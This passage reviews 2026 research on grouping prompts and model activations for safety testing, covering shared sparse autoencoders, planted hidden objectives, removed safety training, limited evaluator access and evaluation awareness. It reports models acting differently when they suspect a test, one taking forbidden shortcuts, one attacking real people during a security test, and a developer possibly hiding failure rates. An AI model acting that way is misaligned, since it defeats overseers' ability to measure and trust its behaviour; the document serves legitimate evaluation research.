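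Researchers can also train one set of features for several models from the start. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four models with about 1 billion weights each. Every model reads the same text and has its own encoder, which converts its activations into scores for a common list of features. In half of the training steps, on average, the active features are chosen using all the models' scores together. The other steps use only one model's scores, so that a tester can later use any of the models by itself. The shared SAE explained 96.6% as much variation as a separate SAE for each model. Ognev and colleagues can then add a new model by training only its encoder, decoder and offsets, while the features and their descriptions stay fixed.

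A shared SAE is useful for comparing clusters across models, because separately trained SAEs tend to find different features. Models can still activate different features from the shared list. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) used a shared SAE that allowed 32 active features at a time. When two models read matching text, their sets of active features had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.6, which means about 24 of the 32 features were the same. The overlap was just as high for a model added after training.

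Fixed features can also miss whatever is new about a model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes each new model with a fixed set of shared features plus a residual, which is whatever those features don't capture. The researchers planted three hidden objectives in each of two models, and in all six cases the top-ranked feature in the residual identified the objective. Suppressing that feature also reduced the planted behaviour. A tester who clustered only on the shared features might get scores that are comparable across models but miss the failure. The study examined the target models' own internals, but the behaviours it recovered were planted, and none of this work on transfer grouped a safety benchmark's prompts.

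Versions of the same model may be easier to compare. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) took successive versions of two Olmo 3 models and extracted from each a direction that separates prompts that look like tests from prompts that look like ordinary use. The directions from versions made after the first round of fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with each other, but only 0.72 (smaller model) and 0.83 (larger model) with those from the base models. Clusters might also change less in later rounds of training than in the step from base model to assistant, but this evidence comes from a single concept.

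A cluster can also stay in place while the model's behaviour changes. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) examined 14 model configurations, some with their safety training removed or altered. One "uncensored" model complied with 97% of harmful requests, even though its separation of harmful and harmless prompts and its refusal direction were both intact. In some other configurations, the prompts were no longer clearly separated or the refusal direction had rotated, so old cluster boundaries would be unreliable.

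If the clusters stay the same but the model's behaviour changes, a crossed table is still useful because the old clusters apply and the failure rates show the change. Anyone who treats an unchanged cluster as proof that the model is still safe would miss it. For each new version, the tester should therefore judge the responses again, report results for the saved groups, and cluster the new activations separately to look for new groups.

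### Testing without the weights

Outside evaluators often can't make clusters from the target model. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described unusually generous access. For six weeks, staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, can use several OpenAI models, read their raw reasoning, and review old transcripts and some internal safety tests. The listed terms don't mention weights or activations. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

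Some evaluators get no early access to models. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic skipped the institute for the first time when it did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1 for pre-release testing.

A reader model can do part of this grouping. It can sort prompts by wording, format or type of attack, and sort the target's responses too. If evaluators use the same reader for every target, the clusters stay the same, which makes targets easier to compare than if evaluators used each target's own activations. The 24 shared features out of 32 suggest that two models process the same text in largely similar ways.

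But the other eight may matter. If a failure depends on something specific to the target, such as an odd habit from its fine-tuning, the reader might scatter the failing prompts across several clusters. Evaluators also can't use a reader to tell whether the target suspected a test. They can still test whether a reader's cluster predicts failures, since this requires only new prompts and responses.

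As a compromise, the developer could keep its weights private by running the evaluators' prompts through the target model itself and returning only a cluster number for each. The evaluators would still judge the responses themselves. They could repeat some prompts under different identifiers to check that the cluster numbers were consistent. But they would have to show the developer their prompts, and would need a promise that it wouldn't train on them.

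### Clusters of prompts that look like tests

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before release. In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the report. Models could therefore process prompts differently depending on how artificial the prompts look, and the clusters might reflect this instead of anything about harm.

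*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows how easily a prompt's artificial appearance can be confused with a model's recognition of a test. Devbunova trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations to distinguish test prompts from ordinary requests. The standard probe was trained only on exam questions and ordinary chat. Another was also trained on conversational test prompts and on chat requests rewritten as exam questions. The table gives the share of each kind of prompt that the probes classified as a test.

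| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions from benchmarks | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary chat requests | 0% | 0% |
| Chat requests rewritten as exam questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to detect the exam format. Clustering would be at least as vulnerable, because it has no labels to correct it. The better probe's results aren't conclusive either, because a language model did all the rewriting and the conversational test prompts came from one dataset. The probe may have learned to recognise those sources.

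It is also unclear how much this affects safety prompts. Neither probe classified any of the 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests. But according to Devbunova, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reported that probes consistently flagged safety benchmarks as tests.

A model's written output is a poor guide to its activations. Heidari and colleagues used activations to separate test prompts from ordinary ones in six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This internal signal's correlation with whether the models mentioned a test was always below 0.19. Evaluators who can read a model's reasoning but not its activations would therefore form different groups from those based on activations. The internal signal may partly reflect format, since the ordinary prompts were real conversations and the test prompts came from benchmarks.

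Clusters that only separate artificial prompts from realistic ones are of little use for finding new kinds of harm, but they can still provide a useful label if the distinction affects behaviour, as it sometimes does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, stating that it was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, but an average over both versions of the task would hide the change in Fable 5.2's behaviour.

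Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that telling models they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for made a large difference. A wrong explanation pushed the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. peralice's added line may have worked because it mentions what the benchmark measures.

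The label "suspects a test" is probably too crude, partly because it would put 96% of the episodes in the institute's test into one group. A better label would record what the model thinks the aim of the test is, for example to finish the task or to respect a restriction.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5.2's internals linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how this changes the model's behaviour. Testers could start by comparing failure rates between transcripts with and without this link, but the most extreme scenarios may also be the easiest to recognise as tests, so recognition might not be the cause of any difference. To isolate its effect, testers would need to write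 an artificial and a realistic version of the same request. They could do this only for combinations of cluster and harm category that already look suspicious.

Failures in the artificial version still count as evidence. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5, which attacked real people during a security test, often reasoned without good grounds that its targets were simulated. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons this way. But the failure rate may be different in real use, since all six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations.

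### Who needs which grouping

Regulators need fixed categories so that companies know in advance what they must test and the same rules apply to every company. Buyers need the categories to compare models on the same terms. Auditors need them to check a developer's published claims and repeat the tests, though they could also use clusters to decide where to look more closely.

Developers can work with clusters that change every month because they have the weights, can write new prompts the same day, and only need to know whether they have found a fault in the current model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar division, with fixed tests for known risks and adversarial audits that search for problems.

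A developer that publishes only category totals could report a 5% failure rate for fraud while knowing about the 60% failure rate on translations. Auditors should therefore ask for the whole table, including the number of prompts in each cell.
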